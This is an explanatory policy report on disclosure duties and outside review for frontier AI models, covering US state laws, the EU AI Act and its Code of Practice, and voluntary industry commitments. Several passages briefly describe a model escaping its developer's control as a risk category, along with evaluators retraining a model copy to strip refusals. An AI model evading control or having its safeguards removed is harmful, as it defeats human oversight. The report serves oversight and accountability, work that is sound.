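# Transparency obligations and independent review for frontier AI models

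## What disclosure and outside review mean, and which developers they reach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Few companies build such models, and since 2023 governments have moved from asking these companies for safety promises to writing duties into law. Disclosure duties require developers to publish documents about the dangers of their models or file them with an authority. Other duties concern outside review, in which people from outside the company test its models or check its conduct. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

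### Who knows what

The people who train a model know what it did in internal tests, which safeguards failed and how the company uses it in its own work. Governments, hospitals that buy the model and the public see the finished product and whatever the company chose to write about it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), these write-ups rarely make clear the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

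Developers also have reasons to present their models well. A developer competes on capability and speed while deciding whether its own product is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. In a June 2024 open letter, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Hiring an outside tester does not remove this conflict of interest if the company picks the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rest on evaluations that companies produced or on vendors that companies selected.

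Secrecy only partly explains why outsiders lack information about frontier models. Developers do not fully understand their own models, so they can disclose only what they have found out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remain very hard to build. Even a reviewer with full access may therefore lack the right test.

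Information about a model can go to the public, to a regulator, or to a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential. Publication reaches the most people. Customers can compare developers, researchers can try to reproduce results, and employees can notice when the company departs from its written plan. But most readers cannot check what they read, and some facts should not be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a developer's reasons for withholding material: malicious actors could use some of it, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are sound, but a developer could also use them to withhold something merely embarrassing, and readers would be unable to tell.

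A regulator can receive information that the public cannot, compare filings from several companies and punish false statements. California's SB 53 provides for disclosure to both the public and the state. Developers may redact sensitive parts of what they publish, and certain risk summaries go to the state in confidence, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise and agility to do this work, and they add that spreading the authority among private reviewers makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

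A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement can read the sensitive material, question staff and publish a conclusion. Buck Shlegeris, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. The public learns that things look acceptable, based on facts it never sees. It learns more than it would from a redacted report, but it has to trust the reviewer's judgement and honesty. The reviewer cannot fine the developer or halt a release.

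### Four kinds of outside review

Suppose a developer called Tarn has just finished training a model. Tarn has a frontier AI framework, which is what US state laws call a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Tarn promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before the model is released, to have a senior officer approve the result, and to monitor the AI agents its own engineers use.

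In an external evaluation, people from outside Tarn test the model or its safeguards. A team of biologists might spend a month trying to extract laboratory instructions for a pathogen and count how often the model helps. This produces new information about the model. The phrase "third-party testing" covers work with different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between outside tests that use a different method to check a safety conclusion and work that gives the developer specialist knowledge or extra staff during a busy period. Tarn could describe both in the same words, but only the tests that use a different method could show that its conclusions are wrong.

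A compliance audit checks whether Tarn did what the law and its own framework require. The auditor looks for the dated test record, the officer's approval and the published report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes this kind of audit as checking whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. Tarn could therefore pass with a dangerous model if its framework set a weak test and Tarn ran it faithfully, or fail with a harmless model because the officer's approval was missing.

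Independent verification goes past procedure to adequacy. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to judge whether an AI developer or system manages risk adequately. An IVO might find that Tarn had followed its framework to the letter and still conclude that one month with a few biologists was too little for a model of this strength. The verdict draws its authority from the government's licence, so a good deal depends on how the government decides who is fit to judge and what "adequately" means. (Verification has a narrower sense as well: Brundage and colleagues use the word for confirming one specific claim, such as a figure for training compute.)

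*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines embedded evaluation as giving independent evaluators access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, typically in the developer's own offices. At Tarn, they could read the agents' logs, ask an engineer why an alert went unanswered, and discover that the monitoring had never covered one of the computing clusters, which nobody could learn by questioning the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the gravest risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the pre-release stage when outside tests have usually taken place. Charnock and colleagues concede that the arrangement has drawbacks for a developer like Tarn, since onsite evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes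 by accident, and hosting them takes up staff time.

The four terms overlap. "Embedded" describes access, "compliance" describes the standard, and an IVO is a type of institution, so an IVO could send embedded staff to Tarn to carry out a compliance audit. Writers also use the terms loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "audit" to mean both checking a company's claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards, with deep access to non-public information, which is much broader than a compliance audit.

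A reviewer who works for a different employer may still depend on the developer. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one accepted way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reserves the term "independent external" for people or bodies with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A laboratory that drew most of its income from Tarn would struggle to meet that definition. Such definitions reflect a worry that review could shield developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

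### How much of the model a reviewer can see

With black-box access, a reviewer sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer would. Brundage and colleagues say most current outside evaluations work this way. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer), its logits (the raw scores behind its choice of each next word) or samples from internal logs. White-box access gives the reviewer everything, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the architecture and the training data.

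If Tarn's model refuses a question about a pathogen, a black-box reviewer cannot easily tell whether the model is capable of answering it. A grey-box reviewer may find part of the answer in the model's chain of thought. A white-box reviewer can briefly retrain a copy of the model to remove the refusals, then ask the question again.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, represents one side of the debate over how much access auditors need. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cites it for the view that rigorous independent evaluation also requires information about training and deployment. But each additional person with access to the weights creates another way someone could steal them. Experiments are needed to determine how much audits improve with deeper access.

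The three levels also leave out some kinds of access. Tarn might offer only outputs, but from a version of the model without its safeguards, which could be more useful for measuring dangerous knowledge than logits from the guarded version. Even with the weights, a reviewer would need minutes, emails and interviews to learn how Tarn's board decided to release the model. Brundage and colleagues include these records and interviews in their inventory of access.

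### Training compute as a threshold

EU and US state laws on frontier models start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, when defining which models they cover. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so compute is a rough stand-in for capability. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold gives developers early notice because they have to plan and pay for a large run in advance. It is harder for outsiders to verify, since few of them know how many chips ran or for how long.

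The usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which brings the total to six. (Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then only the active ones count.)

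Give Tarn's model 10^12 parameters, a trillion, and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, or 15 trillion:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

Tarn's training compute of 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the EU threshold of 10^25 and 10% below the US states' threshold of 10^26. Tarn is therefore presumed to fall under the EU's rules for the most capable models, but it falls outside the states' definition of a frontier model. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total, so another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of either would put Tarn over the states' threshold, at 1.05 × 10^26.

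The European Commission (2025), in an annex to its guidelines on who must comply with the AI Act, provides for estimating compute from hardware as well as from architecture. In general terms, a hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the speed each chip sustains. If each of Tarn's chips sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 25,000 of them would need about 104 days to reach 9 × 10^25 operations. Someone who knew the size of the data centre and the length of the run could check Tarn's figure without learning anything about the model's design.

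Under the state laws, the heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute. They fall on a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Tarn's revenue would matter only once it had trained, or begun training, a model that would exceed the 10^26 compute threshold. The European definition does not include revenue, and its 10^25 threshold is more flexible. METR notes that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

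That discretion matters because a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would reach about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on the European Commission text, they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. A fixed threshold can also miss strong models as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, because capabilities bear more directly on risk. This definition adjusts as the field advances, but a company could not be sure before training whether it would qualify, and somebody would have to choose the tests.

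### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The American statutes concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. According to METR, the New York and Illinois statutes cover the same risks.

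The European term is "systemic risk". The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* quotes the AI Act, which ties the term to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that others build on the model. The definition sets no casualty count or dollar figure. The Code names four systemic risks.

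| | Catastrophic risk (US states) | Systemic risks that the EU Code names |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by lowering barriers for malicious actors |
| Cyberattack | Only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
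| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight | No separate entry |
| Harmful manipulation | No entry | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

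The European and Californian definitions differ most clearly on harmful manipulation. If a political group used Tarn's model to hold millions of deceptive, individually tailored conversations before an election, the European definition could apply. California's does not cover manipulation, and it requires deaths or lost property, which the conversations would probably not cause.

The cyber entries also differ. If criminals steered a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would, on a plain reading, fall outside California's cyber route however many people it killed, because people would be directing the conduct throughout. The Code's entry would cover the attack because the model made it possible. The European list is also open-ended, so a developer's search for systemic risks extends beyond the four named risks to matters such as major accidents, public mental health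 and the concentration of power.

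## 2023–2024: Governments and companies rely on voluntary promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. By then other governments had collected similar promises through the G7 and at two international summits. All of this was voluntary except a reporting rule in an American executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

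### The White House commitments and the executive order

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) sets out the commitments, which range from watermarks to climate research but centre on testing and reporting. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and agreed to draw on independent experts for major releases. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results, though they could withhold results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. They agreed to work towards sharing information with governments and each other about emerging dangers and attempts to get round safeguards.

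These promises covered less than they seemed to. In July they applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that only matched GPT-4 owed no report. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). No one was assigned to check whether companies kept the commitments, and the text set no penalty for breaking them. An Associated Press story carried by PBS on the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without naming an auditor or anyone to hold the companies accountable. The administration acknowledged these limits, calling the commitments "only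 a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

President Biden made some reporting mandatory on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, large general-purpose models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks or could evade human control. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that state laws now use, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

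Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and what red-team tests had found. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

The order did not require publication, so customers and outside researchers would have learned little from these reports. But officials could find out about a large training run before it finished, which none of the voluntary promises guaranteed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. Wang and colleagues note that nobody withdrew the White House commitments.

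### Hiroshima and Bletchley

The G7 governments issued their own code in the same autumn, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It lists eleven actions for developers, among them independent external testing and a public transparency report for every significant new release. Developers should also share information about incidents with each other and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. Companies did not sign the code as they had signed the White House text. The G7 called on them to follow it while governments worked on something more durable, and it left monitoring for later. That job went to the OECD, whose reporting framework drew submissions from 20 organisations in 2025, according to Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*

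In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It matters mainly because the signatories jointly stated that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They only "encourage" developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. No company was a party to the declaration, and the countries did not say what developers should publish or when.

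Companies did take part in a separate session on testing. The chair's statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the European Union, this time without China, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged that they had a growing role in seeing that models were externally evaluated before and after release. But the statement did not commit any company to give a particular body access to a model by a particular date, or to wait for the results before releasing it.

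Governments and companies later disagreed about what the companies had agreed to. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the new UK AI Safety Institute, wrote that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute access to models before release. According to China Daily, people close to the companies told the Financial Times that the companies were not legally obliged to change or delay releases because of the institute's tests, and that they wanted the institute to work faster.

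UK AISI's own account was more positive. Its *Fourth progress report* described "real engagement" from the leading companies and said the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. By November 2024 it had tested 16 models, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Some of those tests may have come after release, because the institute's April 2024 exercise used models that were already public. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Both agreements had been renegotiated and were still in effect in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Governments therefore got access to some models, but the companies could have ended it at any time.

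### Researchers ask for protection

The White House signatories had also promised bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported flaws. In March 2024 a group of researchers complained in an open letter that outsiders who looked for them risked losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the letter, reports that most companies' terms of service banned attempts to get round a model's safeguards, with no exception for people who wanted to report what they found. The researchers knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system reproduced copyrighted images. In its terms, the company warned anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money that "we're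 going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The researchers asked companies for two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, which usually means reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for about 90 days. Without that promise, companies could sue under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protection. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by having universities or nonprofits vet the researchers in advance or by offering an independent appeal after a suspension. Several companies already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion over who counted as acting in good faith, which largely undermined the protection.

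Companies have a reason to set strict terms, since a researcher who coaxes weapons instructions out of a model looks just like a criminal doing the same thing. Longpre and colleagues admit that telling them apart is the hard part of a technical safe harbour. They propose judging conduct afterwards, so that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection. Their evidence that strict terms deter research is fairly thin. It comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, which they point out exclude people who were put off altogether. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear.

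### The Seoul commitments

The most specific promises of the period came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and explain how the company chose them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

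The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would give their home governments more detail. Each company set its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline. An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, objected that the text left open where the thresholds should lie and whether the safeguards were good enough, but granted that commitments on either point are hard to write.

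*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework in September 2024, and one of them, the start-up Magic, was not among the original sixteen signatories. Shortly after the February 2025 deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short, though it failed any company that missed even one component of the promise. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, ten of them original signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other six signatories. IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing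 comparable.

### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of whether companies met the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories met them. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

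Every company described what its models could do, which is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and the best scored 67%.)

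The scores rest largely on public evidence, so 53% is not the share of promises kept. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company could protect its model weights very well and have good reason not to disclose how. Other scoring rules were generous to the companies. Those that make no images or audio passed the watermarking indicators automatically, and the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that undercut it. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without signing anything.

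A company could also publish a Seoul framework that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores don't prove that any company broke a promise, because the companies had not promised in Seoul to meet nuclear industry standards. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

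The Seoul commitments required thresholds clear enough for someone to check whether they had been breached. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable definition. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps such as pausing development.

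Under the Seoul text, companies could revise their approach if they published their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification, and the problem seems to have grown. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, largely from public documents. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

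The letter grades deserve some caution because the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and several reviewers share its worries. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. Mistral replied that the index penalises companies that release their weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls, and that openly scrutinised models help prevent a few firms from deciding what is safe for everyone. That is a fair objection to the grade, but it doesn't explain why METR could not find the framework that Mistral had promised in Seoul.

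Disputes have also arisen over individual models. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a new way. The wording of the promises makes such disputes hard to settle. The White House text calls for a report on every "significant" public release within its scope, but it doesn't define a release or set a deadline for the report.

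### Whether promises were the right tool

Supporters of voluntary promises could point to how little was known about safety testing. A legislature that wanted to require safety tests in 2023 would have had to choose them when the White House text itself called safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry". Wang and colleagues criticize the commitments but acknowledge that they let companies try different methods, aim for more than minimizing legal risk, and use one approach in many countries. The frameworks are some evidence that this happened. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies had collectively worked out a lot. European and Californian lawmakers later built legal duties around these frameworks.

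The approach is weak because it depends on which companies volunteer and whether they keep promises that hurt their business. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other ten signatories. This gap suggests that the promises mostly recorded what the more careful companies were already inclined to do. DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. If one company pauses a dangerous model while its rivals carry on, it loses ground to them, so companies are least likely to keep a promise to pause when a pause is most needed.

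Two weeks after the Seoul summit, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in the June 2024 open letter that companies had only weak duties to inform governments about risks and none to inform civil society groups. They doubted that every company would volunteer what it knew, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, that staff could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline and a board-level safety committee, and that it had been among the first in the industry to call for regulation. It also argued that leaks could help hostile countries.

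Few people on either side thought promises would be enough in the long term. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The UK government, which was in no hurry to legislate, wrote in February 2024 that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models.

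The main disagreement was about timing, with some arguing that the science was too immature for rules. Immature science is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a much weaker reason to let a company withhold the results of tests it has already run. The 2023 executive order had shown that a government could require those results without settling which tests were best. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

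## 2024–2025: Europe drafts its code with a thousand participants, and why broad participation is sought

On 30 September 2024, the day after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, nearly a thousand people joined an online meeting to start work on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act, which had come into force on 1 August, obliged developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it left open practical questions such as who should run the tests. The European Commission wanted to answer them in the code, and it asked companies, campaigners, academics and copyright holders to help.

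### Why rule-makers invite outsiders

One argument for broad participation is that outsiders know things developers don't. Many harms depend on where and how people use a model, and those people often notice the harm before the developer does, so a rule-maker who wants a full list of risks should ask them. In the European process, Reporters Without Borders raised the danger that deepfakes and propaganda pose to reliable news, and the European Writers' Council objected to companies training models on authors' books without asking. The argument assumes that outsiders can put what they know into a form that drafters can use, which is difficult. Someone who runs a crisis helpline may know how a chatbot makes a desperate caller worse but not know what a model developer should measure.

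Even complete knowledge of a risk would not settle whether it is acceptable. If everyone agreed that a model had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of helping to cause an epidemic, the decision to release it would still depend on how to weigh the danger to strangers against the benefits to users and shareholders. If it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people who have no voice in the decision, the developer should not make that judgement alone. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release warning that AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". A sceptic could object that voters already have a say through parliament, and that nobody elected the campaigners who join a consultation. That is a good objection where parliament has set the limit, but the AI Act leaves much of this judgement to the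 code and to developers.

A third argument for broad participation is that it guards against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A handful of developers can gain or lose a great deal from a single clause, while the benefits of a strict clause are spread thinly over millions of people. The developers will therefore lobby hardest, and officials will hear mostly from them. Other participants can contradict the developers' self-serving claims or tell journalists when a clause is removed, but only if they see the same drafts and attend the same meetings as the companies. The regulator must also be able to go against the companies' wishes, which turned out to matter a lot in Europe.

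The last argument for broad participation is that companies sell the same models across borders, and a government has little reason to adopt or enforce rules it had no part in writing. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined which of the UN's 193 member states had endorsed or joined seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them, including 48 of 54 in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

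The advisory body also reports that just seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, but this number means very little because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which has seven member countries. The figure of 118 is more informative, though it depends on what was counted. The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it does not treat a country as involved merely because the EU or the African Union is. According to a slide deck from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, only nine of the 118 rank among the top 60 AI nations. Rules made without the other 109 could still cover nearly every frontier developer, but people in those countries use the models too. The advisory body argues that rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety and to catch incidents that cross borders. It recommended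 a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue at the UN.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the code could help shape global governance of the most capable models. The Commission invited public bodies from around the world to the drafting only as observers, which is a weakness if other governments are to copy the code.

### Thirteen chairs, four working groups

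Article 56 of the AI Act is the legal basis for the code, which, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, spells out the duties in two other articles. Article 53 covers all developers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Office and a board of member-state representatives assess whether the code is adequate, and the Commission may approve it through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give it general validity. Companies choose whether to sign the code.

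Article 56 gives little guidance on who should draft the code. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, point out that no EU legislation regulates how the Commission develops such codes, so the Commission could largely decide the procedure itself. According to Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, it did not have to include civil society at all.

The AI Office chose 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs for their knowledge and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a mix of genders and countries. They ran four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models with systemic risk only. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and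 the other participants commented in meetings and in writing.

The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees at the first meeting. They represented nearly 400 organisations. An opening consultation received 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft received 354, and a survey on the second received 336, so interest held up fairly well.

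| Version | Published | Time for written comments | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | Broad measures, six systemic risks, many open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | Detailed duties with trial performance indicators; a second, weaker tier of risks |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | No performance indicators; discrimination moved to the weaker tier |
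| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | No weaker tier; no whistleblower protections or adequacy assessments; external evaluation kept |

### Who could talk to the drafters

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the process. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. They don't say how many people they interviewed or how they chose them. Their central finding is that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. This doesn't depend on the interviews, because the Commission also says so on its website.

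The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the investigators' sources, did not receive the minutes that the organisers had committed to sharing.

The meetings open to everyone allowed little discussion. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, did not get one, and copied names off the screen to look for allies. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights group Article 19 recalls organisers telling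 them that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigators also argue that the companies used their position to weaken the text. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft made that change. Torchio and Goodger place the change in the second draft, but then the companies would have had no reason to ask for it. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act itself names discrimination and loss of privacy among the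 risks.

The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The chairs may simply have agreed that discrimination, which fairly weak models can also cause, is a poor fit for the Act's definition of systemic risk.

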